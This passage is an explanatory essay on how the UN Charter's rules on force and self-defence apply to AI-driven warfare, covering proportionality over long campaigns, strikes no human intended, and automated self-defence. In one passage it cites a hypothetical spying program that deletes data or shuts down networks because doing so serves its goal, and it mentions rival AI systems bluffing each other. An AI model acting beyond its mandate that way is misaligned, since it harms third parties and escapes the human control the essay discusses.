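If the same approach applies to a long campaign, the 500 deaths a day count together. According to Roscini, damage to the environment and to other states also counts. He notes that critics have called Israel's operations in Lebanon in 2006 and in Gaza since 2023 disproportionate because of how much damage they caused. An attack can therefore comply with IHL and still contribute to a total that violates the Charter. This test matters only for the side that claims self-defence, because the aggressor's entire use of force is already illegal.

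### Does the test still apply once a war is under way?

Lieblich (2020), in *On the Continuous and Concurrent Application of Ad Bellum and In Bello Proportionality*, distinguishes a "static" approach to proportionality in self-defence from a "continuous" one. Under the static approach, proportionality stops applying, at least in some wars, after the initial decision to use force. The scholar Yoram Dinstein argues that once self-defence has become a full war, a state may destroy the enemy's army regardless of proportionality.

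Völkerrechtsblog's *Evaluating Israel's Strikes in Iran* (2025) applies similar reasoning to Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. It argues that the two countries had been in an armed conflict since at least April 2024, when Iran attacked Israel directly, so lawyers should judge the new strikes mainly under IHL. If that is right, two states that have exchanged fire once could largely escape the Charter's limit on total force until their conflict ends, which could take decades.

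Lieblich defends the continuous approach, which Roscini also accepts. The Court's decisions fit this approach better than the static one. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the Court counted against the United States that American operations had continued long after any armed attack by Nicaragua could reasonably be contemplated. That kind of assessment can't be made on the first day of a response. The static approach also stops limiting the response just as deaths begin to accumulate.

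Still, Lubell and Cohen doubt that states have accepted continuous application, and its exact meaning is unclear. Green and Waters (2015) would keep IHL as the main law on targeting, with the conditions of self-defence adding a constraint in limited circumstances.

Even a test that applies throughout the war may not limit the total harm much. Many lawyers ask only whether the defender used more force than it needed, which Lubell and Cohen regard as a question of necessity. They give the example of a police officer who can stop a fleeing traffic offender only by shooting. The shot may be necessary, but it is grossly disproportionate. Suppose a state can stop a series of minor border raids only with 10,000 lawful attacks that are expected to kill 5,000 civilians in total. The campaign may pass if necessity is the only test, but it should fail if the law also weighs the harm against what the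 campaign achieves. A state resisting a full invasion might be able to justify the same toll under that broader test.

Lubell and Cohen argue that the law should develop a separate rule of "strategic proportionality", under which the overall harm of a war must not outweigh its legitimate strategic aims. The rule would bind every party to every armed conflict, including civil wars and wars with armed groups, where lawyers dispute whether the Charter's rules apply.

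Their evidence that states already behave this way is weak. For example, they point out that the United States left Vietnam and Israel left Lebanon without winning. But governments often end wars because their own losses are too high, not because they feel legally bound to. The proposal does address the gap that Israel's argument about Gaza exposed. Beer (2017), in *Military Strategy*, similarly calls strategy the "blind spot" of IHL.

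### Who could apply it in time?

A court will usually rule far too late to affect the war. Iran brought its case in November 1992, and the International Court of Justice decided it 11 years later, more than 15 years after Praying Mantis (*Case concerning Oil Platforms*, 2003). The Security Council can act during a war, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In practice, only the government fighting the war can apply the test in time to make a difference.

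Lubell and Cohen would give this task to political leaders and the high command, not to soldiers in the field. Leaders would assess total harm at the start of the war, at their regular meetings, and before approving new targeting policies, new "target banks" or weapons that greatly change the potential harm. Switching on a system that multiplies the daily number of targets by 20 would be a good reason for an assessment.

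Regular meetings may be too infrequent, however. Suppose that ministers want to reconsider the campaign after every 250 expected civilian deaths. At 50 attacks a day, they would have to meet every ten days, but at 1,000 a day, every 12 hours. A government could instead set a limit on the attacks' combined expected harm in advance, and have the targeting software stop approving non-urgent attacks once the total reaches that limit. Ministers would then have to decide openly whether to continue.

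Software could keep the running total of civilian harm. Roscini describes systems that combine satellite images, intercepted communications and battlefield reports to assess whether an operation is still proportionate. But the total would be accurate only if the estimates for each target were. If the records wrongly list a school as part of a military base, as they reportedly did in Minab, the software may count no children there. Officers would have to correct the total as reports of actual deaths came in, which can take weeks to confirm.

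### Would a faster war be a shorter one?

Defenders of rapid attacks can reply that a faster war may end sooner and kill fewer people overall. The idea dates back at least to 1863, when Francis Lieber, who drafted rules for the Union army in the American Civil War, wrote that "sharp wars are brief". *War without limits* (2025), by an author who has served as an Australian army lawyer, criticises this theory and finds no historical justification for it outside Europe.

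Whether the reply holds depends partly on whether AI helps a force finish a fixed list of targets sooner or keeps adding targets. Suppose each attack kills 0.5 civilians on average, and hunger, disease and enemy fire kill another 40 each day of the war.

| Hypothetical war | Attacks a day | Days | Civilians killed by the attacks | Civilians killed by other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
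| Slow | 50 | 100 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 6,500 |
| Fast, same targets | 1,000 | 5 | 2,500 | 200 | 2,700 |
| Fast, four times as many targets | 1,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 800 | 10,800 |

If the fast war hits the same 5,000 targets as the slow one, it kills 3,800 fewer people, but if it hits 20,000, it kills more people despite being 80 days shorter. At these rates, the fast war is less deadly only if it ends within about 12 days.

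Good evidence for the reply would come from comparing campaigns with similar aims and similarly matched opponents, and counting all civilian deaths until the fighting stopped for good. Without such matching, researchers could mistake the effect of strength for the effect of speed, because strong armed forces tend both to attack faster and to win sooner. Dated target lists would also help by showing whether software added targets as quickly as the force destroyed them, but armed forces rarely publish these lists. The war in Gaza gives reason to doubt that speed brings a quick end. Israel reportedly used AI to find targets from the early weeks, and the war still went on for two years before the ceasefire of October 2025. One case cannot settle the matter, because the war might have lasted even longer without AI.

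The reply is also much weaker under IHL than under the Charter. A government can use it to defend a campaign under the Charter, because duration is one measure of proportionality in self-defence. IHL counts only the "concrete and direct military advantage" expected from an attack, so the general hope of an earlier peace cannot justify a strike whose civilian harm is otherwise excessive. Dill (2015), in *The 21st-Century Belligerent's Trilemma*, describes this as a conflict between international law, which requires states to fight by a logic of "sufficiency", and modern strategy, which rewards efficiency.

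## Does a strike that no human intended violate the UN Charter?

AI systems can hit a country that nobody meant to attack. Suppose that state A sends an armed drone to destroy a rocket launcher in state B, near B's border with state C. A software fault makes the drone miscalculate its position. It crosses into C, misidentifies a lorry as a launcher, and attacks it, killing nine people. Nobody in A meant to attack C or knew that the drone was there.

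The Pentagon calls a strike that no human intended an "unintended engagement". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, attributes such strikes to poor training data, unfamiliar surroundings and enemy tricks. The last two can also make a weapon's test results misleading.

Article 2(4) does not mention intention or mistakes, and international law has no general rule on whether a state must be at fault to be responsible for a breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, left that question to each specific rule when it drafted the standard articles on state responsibility. Under some rules, a state is responsible only if it was at fault, for example because it acted intentionally or negligently, while under others it is responsible for what it did regardless of intent.

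Nine deaths are clearly the kind of harm that Article 2(4) covers. Lawyers disagree about much smaller harm. Buchan thinks the ban applies only to sufficiently serious uses of force, while Pobjie (2024), in *Elements of ‘Use of Force’*, finds no minimum. Buchan also thinks that flying into another country's airspace is not enough, citing the Security Council's refusal in 1960 to condemn an American spy flight over the Soviet Union as aggression. On this view, A's drone uses force against C when it fires, not when it crosses the border. An unarmed surveillance drone could also use force by crashing into a house.

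### Three versions of intention

Most writers on Article 2(4) think that a state breaches it only by using force intentionally, but they do not all mean the same thing by intention. Buchan distinguishes three versions:

- The state must intend to hit a specific target, and hit it.
- The state must intend to use force against a specific state, and hit that state. Buchan calls this hostile intent, and most writers who have looked at the question closely prefer it.
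- The state must intend to use force, no matter against whom.

| Does A breach Article 2(4)? | Intent to hit a specific target | Intent against a specific state | Intent to use force at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's drone hits the wrong building in B | No | Yes | Yes |
| A's drone hits C instead of B | No | No | Yes |
| A malfunction launches A's missile, which hits C | No | No | No |
| A's unarmed drone crashes and kills people in B | No | No | No |

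If the law requires hostile intent, C can complain that A violated its sovereignty, but not that A used force against it. The broadest version of the intent requirement would cover the stray drone and most other accidents with autonomous weapons, because a commander who activates one intends it to attack something. It would not cover a system that nobody meant to use for force, such as Buchan's hypothetical spying software that starts deleting data or shutting down networks because doing so helps it reach its goal.

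Buchan adds that a state can have hostile intent without wanting to use force, if it is virtually certain that its actions will lead to force. A single flight will rarely meet that test. But suppose each flight has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a strike on C. Over 5,000 flights, the chance of at least one strike on C is 99.3%. Whether A intended force against C then depends on whether lawyers assess the single flight or the whole campaign, and Buchan's definition does not specify which.

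### Arguments for requiring intention

Supporters of an intention requirement often read Article 2(4) as the successor to the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". A state wages aggressive war on purpose, so they argue that a violation of Article 2(4) must also be intentional. Buchan replies that the Charter bans "force" rather than "war", including force used in any manner inconsistent with the UN's purposes.

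They also rely on the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is free to decide. The legal scholar Christian Henderson regards force as a kind of intervention and finds the idea of unintentional coercion close to a contradiction, so he concludes that force also requires intention. Buchan accepts that the rules against intervention and force have a common origin but thinks they have since separated, so that the first bans coercion and the second bans violence. An example from Pobjie supports him. A state that sends soldiers to evacuate its citizens from unrest abroad is not trying to dictate the host government's policy, but it may still be using force on that government's territory.

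Article 2(4) also bans threats of force, and Buchan agrees that a state cannot make a threat by accident. But he sees no reason why a use of force must also be intentional just because the same sentence covers both.

Pobjie finds more support for intention in the Charter's text than Buchan does. States must "refrain" from using force "against" another state, and Pobjie thinks this wording strongly indicates that the action itself must be deliberate. This would exclude from the prohibition a missile that launches by itself, but not one that a crew fires at the wrong place. Buchan lists Pobjie among the writers who require intention, but Pobjie concludes only that hostile intent is one sign among several that a state has used force.

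Past accidents offer some support for the intention requirement. In 1968 Swiss artillery mistakenly fired five shells into Liechtenstein during an exercise. In 1965 the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) attacked the Federation of South Arabia because of what it called a pilot's error. Olivier Corten, a leading defender of the requirement, notes that no state invoked Article 2(4) in either case. But Tom Ruys, who has studied the same kind of incident, warns that silence does not necessarily express a legal view, and Buchan adds that states may prefer to settle genuine mistakes through diplomacy.

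### The Belgrade embassy and later evidence

Both sides of this debate cite the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to support their position. An American aircraft hit the embassy in May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, killing several Chinese citizens and injuring many more. The pilots used a CIA map that officials had revised in 1997 and 1998 without noticing that the embassy had moved in 1996.

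At the Security Council, China protested against a gross violation of its sovereignty and of the treaties on diplomatic relations, but did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching Article 2(4). Supporters of an intention requirement conclude that China saw no breach, because the United States had meant to attack Yugoslavia, not China. Buchan reads the debate differently, because China said that the United States had "attacked" its embassy and that NATO had to take responsibility whether or not the bombing was deliberate. Russia and Iraq said that the bombing violated the UN Charter.

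If these governments had Article 2(4) in mind, they may have thought it enough that the United States intended to use force against somebody. They may instead have thought that the mistake about the map was negligent, or that fault did not matter. Buchan prefers the last explanation because the protests did not depend on intent or negligence.

This is weak evidence for his view. The rules China named were sovereignty and diplomatic law, and its words fit a complaint under those rules just as well. Russia considered NATO's whole campaign a violation of the Charter, so its remark may have had little to do with the mistake. The debate weakens the claim that China accepted an intention requirement, but it does not show that states reject one.

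Iran took a clearer position after the *Vincennes* shot down its airliner in 1988. It told the ICJ that the crew had fired deliberately, but that a mistake "would not have made the act of shooting it down any less unlawful". Iran also accused the crew of gross negligence, so lawyers can also cite its argument in support of a negligence standard. Iran and the United States settled the case before the Court ruled.

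Buchan's best evidence comes from more recent statements by many governments on how international law applies to cyber operations. He finds none that requires intention or negligence for a breach of Article 2(4). Australia and New Zealand consider effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the United States has listed intent as one factor among several. Nuno Marques, who studies law and cybersecurity, sees a gradual shift in these statements from intentions to consequences. But the statements concern operations that somebody deliberately launched, and they mainly explain when a cyber operation is harmful enough to count as force. The governments may not have been thinking about a weapon that hits the wrong country.

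Because state practice is unclear, the practical consequences of each reading matter more. Buchan argues that victims would struggle to prove what a state intended, and that an intention requirement would leave gaps where machines are least predictable. The British jurist Ian Brownlie made a similar objection in 1963. AI makes intention even harder to prove, because the best evidence of what A told its drone to attack is in A's own mission files.

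### How close must the causal link be?

A rule without a fault requirement could make a state responsible for every freak accident. Buchan avoids this by requiring that the state cause the harm both in fact and in law.

A state is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened but for its conduct. A easily meets this test, since nobody in C would have died if A had not launched its drone. If an enemy tricked the drone into attacking the lorry, both A and the enemy are factual causes. But when several causes would each have been enough, the test oddly counts none of them. Suppose that three states' software disables the same military network at the same moment, and any one of the programs would have done so alone. The network would still have been disabled if any one state had not acted, so no state meets the test. Some scholars propose a broader test for such cases, but Buchan finds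 little sign that international courts have adopted it.

Legal causation limits how far responsibility extends along a chain of events. Norway considers how directly a cyber operation leads to the harm. A strict test of directness would exclude indirect effects, such as the death of a patient after ransomware locks a hospital out of its computers. The United States asks whether the harm is a "proximate" result, a term Buchan finds too vague to separate near causes from remote ones. He prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the harm in the ordinary course of events. Australia, New Zealand and the African Union use similar language.

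Under this test, the reason for the drone's failure matters:

- If A did not adequately test the navigation software, it is responsible. Buchan thinks that almost any harm is foreseeable when a state uses a system whose behaviour it cannot predict.
- If A ignored a forecast of high winds and the drone crashed in them, A is responsible. If the forecast was good and a freak storm brought the drone down, it is not.
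- If an enemy jammed the drone, A is responsible if it should have known that the drone was vulnerable, for instance because a similar one had crashed after jamming. It is not responsible if the method was unprecedented.

Marques would excuse few states on the last ground, because security researchers have documented the common ways of deceiving AI systems. An enemy that tricks a drone into misidentifying its target may also be responsible, because it can foresee that somebody will be hit. A state that jams a drone may reasonably expect only to cut it off from its operator.

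Buchan's test is less settled than these examples suggest. His definition requires that a reasonable state would have foreseen that force *would* result, but he sometimes holds a state responsible because force *could* result. In one of his examples, a state plants malicious software in the closed network of a nuclear facility and takes reasonable steps to keep it there. A technician accidentally releases it onto the internet, and it causes damage in other countries. Buchan holds the state that planted it responsible because such an escape was foreseeable.

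The difference between "would" and "could" may decide most cases involving AI systems. If A's tests show that one flight in 1,000 ends in a strike on the wrong country, A can foresee that the next flight could end that way, but not that it would. If a possibility is enough, A is responsible for every kind of failure that its tests reveal, which is close to the strict liability that Buchan wants to avoid. If A must expect the failure on a particular flight, it escapes responsibility even after 5,000 flights, which would produce five such strikes on average. It would be better to ask what A should have expected from the number of flights it planned.

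Buchan argues that foreseeability differs from negligence because a state can be responsible even if it did everything reasonable to prevent the harm, as in the nuclear facility example. In the hacking and jamming cases, though, A largely escapes responsibility by testing and securing its system properly, much as it would under a negligence rule. Buchan requires A to be "reasonably confident" about how the system will behave, but does not say how confident. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and even that rate might be low enough for ten flights over a desert but not for thousands along a border.

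### Can an accident be an armed attack?

Even if A broke the law, C may respond with force only if it has suffered an armed attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the "Armed Attack" Threshold in International Law* (International Law Studies, 2026), Katie Johnston argues that AI makes little difference to this threshold, even when a system is fully autonomous. An armed attack does not require a mental element such as fault or intention. Whether force amounts to an armed attack depends on its gravity, and a missile that destroys a barracks does the same damage whether a general or a program launched it. It also doesn't matter whether the launch was based on a mistake.

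Johnston accepts that AI raises questions about imminence. She expects other rules to decide many of the consequences, especially those on which acts count as a state's own. But she opposes changing the definition of an armed attack to anticipate how those rules will develop.

Some of the ICJ's statements are hard to reconcile with this view. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court considered a missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker, in Kuwaiti waters. The Court said that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that ship and was "simply programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters". It also found no evidence that Iran had aimed its alleged mine-laying specifically at the United States. In *Nicaragua*, the Court said it knew too little about the circumstances and "possible motivations" of certain border incursions to decide easily whether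 they were armed attacks.

Green, in *Self-Defence*, thinks the Court was wrong to suggest that intention matters. He gives the example of a state laying mines in an international shipping lane without warning anyone, and a foreign ship hitting one and sinking. The state has violated both IHL and the Charter, but under the Court's approach the ship's country might have no right to defend itself, because the mines were not aimed at anyone in particular. Green thinks requiring intent could therefore encourage indiscriminate attacks. He also finds no treaty that contains this requirement, and no sign that states apply it when they assess claims of self-defence.

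Autonomous weapons make his objection much stronger. A weapon that searches the sea for a certain type of warship resembles the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*, since nobody aims it at a particular vessel before launch. If the victim state had to prove that the attacker had chosen its ship, the attacker could weaken the victim's right of self-defence by giving its weapons vaguer instructions. Requiring only an intention to attack somebody would solve this problem but would still not cover a strike caused by a malfunction.

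The meanings of Articles 2(4) and 51 are also linked, because an armed attack under Article 51 is a grave use of force under Article 2(4). If an act without hostile intent is not a use of force, it cannot be an armed attack. Anyone who agrees with Johnston therefore has good reason to reject the hostile-intent reading of Article 2(4) too.

A lawyer could accept Buchan's view of Article 2(4) and still require intention for an armed attack. A would then be responsible for the nine deaths, but C could not treat them as grounds for self-defence. This would close the gap in responsibility without letting an accident start a war, but C would have to know what A intended before it could tell whether it had a right to defend itself. If 40 more drones were on their way because of the same fault, C would need some other legal ground for using force to stop them.

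If intention is not required, a grave enough accident gives the victim state a right of self-defence. The ICJ's gravity threshold excludes minor incidents. Five stray shells from Switzerland would probably not reach it, but nine deaths might. The United States does not accept the threshold, so in its view any accident that violates Article 2(4) could in principle justify a forcible response. If Buchan is also right that a state can violate that article without fault, American law officers could not dismiss a deadly drone crash just because it was unintended.

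### How necessity limits the response

A state with a right of self-defence may still use force only when it is necessary. If A's drone fired once and crashed, and A has grounded the others, there is no attack left to stop, so bombing A would be an unlawful reprisal. On this reasoning, even if the embassy bombing was an armed attack, China could not lawfully have bombed an American base in response unless it had reason to expect another attack.

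Pobjie notes that hostile intent may fit better here than in the definition of an armed attack. C can decide whether an attack has occurred without knowing A's intention, but the intention helps C predict whether more attacks will follow. An admitted software fault, a prompt call to C's government and an order grounding the fleet all suggest that the danger has passed. If A denies everything while its other drones keep flying towards the border, C has good reason to expect another strike.

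Suppose that 40 of A's drones stray into C, out of contact and with three hours of fuel left. C may shoot them down, because they will keep attacking even if A's generals want them to stop. Bombing A's control room would be much harder to justify, because the drones no longer take orders from it and bombing it would not stop them. If A has another 40 drones with the same software on a runway and refuses to ground them, C may need to destroy them there. But if those drones are the only threat, proportionality in self-defence would still not allow C to destroy the rest of A's air force.

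Green would apply the same objective approach to C, so the lawfulness of C's response would depend on whether the response was necessary, not on whether C acted out of anger or good intentions.

How well necessity restrains C therefore depends on what its government can find out, and how quickly. C cannot tell from a radar track that a drone has miscalculated its position. A can make restraint easier by telling C how many drones are missing, where they probably are and how to jam them, which would also give C an alternative to using force against A's territory. But if the same fault causes a third stray strike, C could reasonably expect a fourth. If A still refused to withdraw the drones, force against their launch site could become necessary, even though A had never wanted a war with C.

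## May a state let a machine decide when to act in self-defence?

Software can alert a government to an incoming missile within seconds, and could also order a response. Neither the UN Charter nor customary law expressly requires a person to make that decision. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, finds no legal ground for ruling out autonomous weapons in self-defence altogether. In her view, whether using one is lawful depends mainly on how people programmed it and whether they activated it in the right circumstances.

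The usual conditions of self-defence would still apply if a system responded by itself: an armed attack must have begun or, for those who accept this ground, be imminent; no peaceful alternative can be reasonably available; and the response must fit the aim of stopping the attack. Roscini notes that, according to the ICJ, the test of necessity is objective and leaves states no "measure of discretion". A government would therefore have to show that force was necessary, not just that its software had recommended it.

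### The *Caroline* formula

On 29 December 1837, British officers in Canada watched an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, carry supplies to Canadian rebels on an island in the Niagara River. That night a few dozen of their men rowed to the American side, set the ship on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain claimed self-defence, but in 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

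Webster meant these words to restrict self-defence, although a system that reacts in milliseconds might seem ideal when there is no moment for deliberation. He wanted Britain to show that warning the people on board would have been useless and that the raiders could not have waited for daylight. He also insisted that self-defence permits "nothing unreasonable or excessive".

Read literally, the formula supports letting a machine decide only when a person would have no time to think. A government with an hour has a moment for deliberation and must use it to look for alternatives. Earlier warning can therefore weaken the case for force. If software detects an enemy's preparations a week before analysts would have, the government gains a week to negotiate or strengthen its defences.

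Some lawyers apply a looser standard, under which a state may act in the "last feasible window of opportunity" before an attack, particularly against cyber operations or weapons of mass destruction. A machine applying this standard would have to estimate both whether the enemy will attack and whether the state could still defend itself if it waited. The second estimate depends as much on the state's own defences as on the enemy's plans.

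### Intercepting a missile and striking its launcher

Missile defence is the easiest case. Kleczkowska follows Dinstein in holding that an armed attack begins when the missile is launched, before it hits anything. The defender is therefore reacting to an attack already under way, so the dispute about imminent attacks does not arise. She considers systems such as Iron Dome indisputably legal because they do not strike first. If an interceptor destroys an unmanned missile over the defender's own territory, it is doubtful that the defender has used force against another state at all.

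The software still has to calculate where the missile is heading. In August 2017 North Korea fired a missile over Japan into the Pacific, and Japan did not try to shoot it down.

Intercepting a missile and bombing its launcher are separate decisions. Suppose a launcher in state B fires a missile at state A, which has eight minutes to intercept it. Bombing the launcher will not stop that missile, so A may do it only if it can reasonably expect further attacks. If the launcher takes 40 minutes to reload, A's ministers have about half an hour to find out who ordered the launch, call B's government and decide. But if there are another 30 loaded launchers in the same valley, the ministers may have only a minute or two.

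The 30 launchers are the best case for an automatic strike on B's territory. A's leaders could authorise one beforehand for a narrowly defined situation, such as when radar detects one launcher firing at A while others prepare to fire. People would then have set the condition, and the machine would only check whether the facts met it. This fits Kleczkowska's view that human control lies mainly in programming and activation. But she also argues that designers cannot foresee every situation, and that necessity depends on the circumstances at the time of the response. For example, ministers who approved a plan in January may not have foreseen a launch in June by mutinous soldiers whom B's government is trying to stop.

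A also needs to know more about the attacker to strike back than to intercept a missile, because an interceptor works the same way whoever fired the missile. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, imagine a program that causes deadly explosions in another country's power stations and military installations. The state whose servers run the program denies having created it but refuses to shut it down. The article leaves open whether the victim state may fire a missile at the servers without knowing who is behind the attack.

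| What A must establish | To intercept the missile | To destroy the launcher | To strike before any launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An armed attack | The missile is heading for A | The missile came from this launcher, and more are likely to follow | An attack is unavoidable and very close |
| No peaceful alternative | Usually obvious | A demand to stop would fail or come too late | Talks, warnings and other measures would fail |
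| A response that fits | The interceptor stops the missile | Destroying the launcher helps to stop further attacks | The strike is no larger than needed to prevent the expected attack |
| Main evidence | Radar | Radar, plus intelligence about B's intentions | Mostly intelligence about B's intentions |

Software can make most of the judgements in the second column because they depend largely on speed, height and direction. Those in the other two columns depend increasingly on what people in B have decided or might still decide.

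### Finding an alternative to force

While an attack is under way, lawyers nearly always presume that peaceful measures are inadequate. Looking for alternatives to force matters more before an attack or during a pause in one, and Roscini thinks AI could help find them. AI could simulate how a crisis would develop under sanctions or negotiations. It could also use intelligence, diplomatic messages and records of past conflicts to estimate whether an attack is coming and how large it would be. After an attack, it might estimate whether the attacker will strike again. Roscini compares this to the software some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

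Courts have data on many defendants, though, whereas states have suffered relatively few recognised armed attacks since 1945, and in very different circumstances. Roscini sees this as a serious problem, as do Deeks and colleagues. If a program found ten comparable crises and eight had ended in an attack, it might estimate an 80% chance of attack in the next one, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 97%. With 800 attacks in 1,000 crises, the interval would run only from 77% to 82%.

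A state must judge necessity on the information reasonably available to it, and Roscini suggests that AI could make this duty more demanding. A government whose own simulations showed that sanctions would probably work would find it hard to argue that bombing was its only option.

A victim state is also generally expected to demand that the attacker stop before it responds with force, unless the demand would be pointless. Roscini, drawing on Boothby, concludes that a system with the power to use force must either make this demand itself or leave a person enough time to make it. The demand may be especially useful when the attacker's weapons are autonomous, because the attacking government may not know what they have done. But its officials may need ten minutes to find out what their own forces are doing, so a system that waited five seconds for an answer would not give them a real chance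 to stop.

### Why the rules are hard to code

Roscini doubts that these rules can be coded, mainly because they depend on ideas such as "reasonable" and "excessive". He argues that AI systems recognise objects but cannot understand concepts or reason abstractly. This argument is less convincing now that language models can set out and compare legal arguments about whether a response was reasonable. The harder problem is that nobody can reliably check their answers. Engineers can test image-recognition software on a million labelled photographs of vehicles, but the ICJ has ruled on only a few claims of self-defence, and lawyers still argue about what those rulings mean.

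Governments would also program different rules. Deeks and colleagues expect a state reluctant to use force to train its system on different historical examples than a more willing state would. If an attack damages one patrol boat, a system built on the American view could treat it as an armed attack because any unlawful force qualifies, while one built on the ICJ's view would have to assess whether the attack was grave enough. A new government might take a different view of the law, and engineers would then have to change the system.

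As Roscini accepts, proportionality in self-defence would be easier to program if it only meant matching the scale of the attack, because that is largely arithmetic. But on the reading he and most scholars prefer, how much force is proportionate depends on what the enemy will do next. If B sinks two of A's ships, a program that only compared losses might allow A to sink two in return. Yet A may not need to sink any if B has already ordered its fleet home for good, and sinking two may not be enough if ten more of B's ships are closing in.

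AI could still supply part of the answer. Deeks and colleagues suggest that it might recommend striking a command centre instead of a missile site because this would stop the attack more effectively. Other software could predict blast damage or estimate how many civilians are nearby. For nuclear weapons, a system would have to judge whether the state's survival was at stake, since this is the only situation in which the ICJ left open whether their use could be lawful.

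### Automatic responses to cyberattacks

Governments will probably feel the most pressure to automate self-defence against cyber attacks, because these can do their damage before anyone reads the warning. A program that responded automatically would have to classify the intrusion as an armed attack, a less serious use of force or some other unlawful interference, since the law allows different responses to each. It would then have to choose a response that was necessary and proportionate.

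Deeks and colleagues recommend that any automatic counter-operation do only what is needed to halt the attack until a person can assess the situation. The system should also raise an alarm. Political and military leaders would decide on anything further, even where the law of self-defence might allow a larger response. For example, if an attacker were shutting down hospitals through a single server, the program might first block the traffic and disable the server only if blocking failed. It would not attack the other country's military networks.

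This is a sensible limit, partly because it reduces the need to predict every step the program will take. Deeks and colleagues note that a state may be unable to predict how a neural network will respond but could still be confident that the response will stay within legal limits. That confidence is easier to justify for a program that can disable one server than for one that can choose among thousands of targets. The limit also gives governments a chance to intervene before two automated systems draw their countries into an armed conflict that neither country chose.

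### When the Security Council acts

A state may have to stop even a lawful response before finishing it, because the right of self-defence lasts only until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Roscini argues that these measures can be of any kind but must be effective.

A computer could easily detect a new Security Council resolution, but this would not settle whether the right of self-defence had ended. The Council demanded that Iraq withdraw from Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the day of the invasion. Four days later it imposed sanctions and, in the same resolution, affirmed the right of self-defence. Iraqi troops stayed in Kuwait, so on Roscini's reading neither measure had suspended Kuwait's right to defend itself. Somebody had to judge whether the Council's measures were working, and that judgement could change from week to week.

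Roscini therefore wants a person to be able to halt an AI-run response if the Council takes effective action. A person would also need that power if a peaceful solution became available or somebody discovered an error. The requirement would make little difference to an interception lasting seconds, because the Council could not meet in time. But it would rule out sending drones on a mission of several days with no way to recall them. A force could comply by keeping a reliable link to its weapons, or by sending them out for short periods and requiring a new human decision before each launch.

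### Attacks that are years away

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard argue that future AI systems with a physical form should be able to authorise action in self-defence against a grave threat that is not imminent. They accept that this is highly controversial.

They worry that existing law can make a state wait too long. In their example, the island state of Europa faces a nuclear-armed rival, Hegemone, whose leaders openly call Europa an enemy. Hegemone carries out increasingly serious cyberattacks and masses troops nearby for what it says is an exercise. Europa cannot show that an attack is imminent. But if it waits until nuclear missiles are in the air, there may soon be nothing left to defend, and any response beyond interception might be little more than retaliation.

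Grimal and Pollard propose a test with three phases. The AI would first verify that the threat was credible and grave. It would then assess whether force would be necessary on the date of the expected attack. For example, if it calculated in 2021 that the state would have no alternative to force in 2029, using force in 2021 could count as a last resort. Finally, it would check that the target was lawful under IHL and that the expected civilian harm was not excessive. It would also have to consider how the damage could be repaired after the war, which current law does not require.

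They mainly have in mind propaganda that turns a population against its leaders, possibly to the point of violence. They think this could do less harm than a bombing campaign after an attack. They discuss direct force only briefly, but suggest their safeguards could apply to it too.

Roscini replies that this reasoning mistakes probability for certainty. Grimal and Pollard compare their AI to a chess engine that has calculated every move, though they admit that the real world has far more variables than a chessboard. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an election, a death or a treaty removes the threat. The chance that the threat lasts eight years is then 0.9⁸, or 43%. For an attack eight years ahead to be 95% likely, the yearly chance of such a change would have to be no more than about 0.6%.

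Even a perfect forecast would not make force necessary now. As Roscini points out, the state would still have to show that no peaceful means of preventing the attack was reasonably available, and eight years leave plenty of time to try some. Grimal and Pollard avoid this difficulty only by testing necessity at the end of those years. Their proposal also contradicts its own premise that the attack is inevitable. If propaganda can prevent the attack, diplomacy or stronger defences might too.

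They also argue that an AI should be allowed to act when acting sooner would cause less harm. The law of self-defence applies a different test, necessity, which requires the state to look for alternatives to force. Suppose there is a 90% chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and a first strike would certainly prevent it but kill 800. Waiting has an expected toll of 900, so a program that compared only these two options would recommend the strike. But if negotiations could halve the chance of an attack, the expected toll would fall to 450. The program can consider negotiations only if somebody has included that option or the program can find it itself.

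Under the new rule, Hegemone could claim the same right to act early if it had a similar AI that predicted Europa would use force first. Each forecast would then make the other more likely to come true. Grimal and Pollard discuss rival systems that bluff each other, but treat this as a complication that better technology could overcome.

Kleczkowska would let AI help assess whether an attack is coming but would require a person to authorise any force used before the attack begins. Lawyers disagree on when, if ever, such force is lawful, so programmers would have no settled rule to build into the system. *The Twelve-Day Iran-Israel War and Reconsidering the Criterion of Immediacy*, a 2026 study by Iranian scholars, also supports using AI to analyse signals of a threat, provided that people make the legal judgement. It finds that assessing the threat in the June 2025 war meant interpreting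 many signals at once, including cyber activity and patterns of hostile conduct.

Governments may still be tempted to stretch the law. Iruobe and Uhumuavbi (2026) argue in *Retaliatory sovereignty* that claims of self-defence increasingly rely on predictive risk assessments and algorithms that identify threats. Roscini thinks, as do Deeks and colleagues, that it would not be enough for a system to state only that an attack is 90% likely. The system should also give its grounds, such as satellite images of troop movements or the rival's behaviour in earlier crises. Leaders could then look for missing evidence, and the government could explain itself to the Security Council.

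A state can have good grounds to expect an attack that never comes. Deeks and colleagues cite Iraqi troop movements near Kuwait in the 1990s as threatening behaviour that need not lead to an attack. Iraq massed troops there in July 1990 and invaded in August. It massed troops there again in October 1994, and a program trained on the first crisis would probably have predicted another invasion. The United States sent forces to the region, the Security Council demanded a withdrawal, and the Iraqi troops pulled back without attacking. The Council could act before any armed attack because Article 39 of the Charter lets it respond to a threat to the peace.

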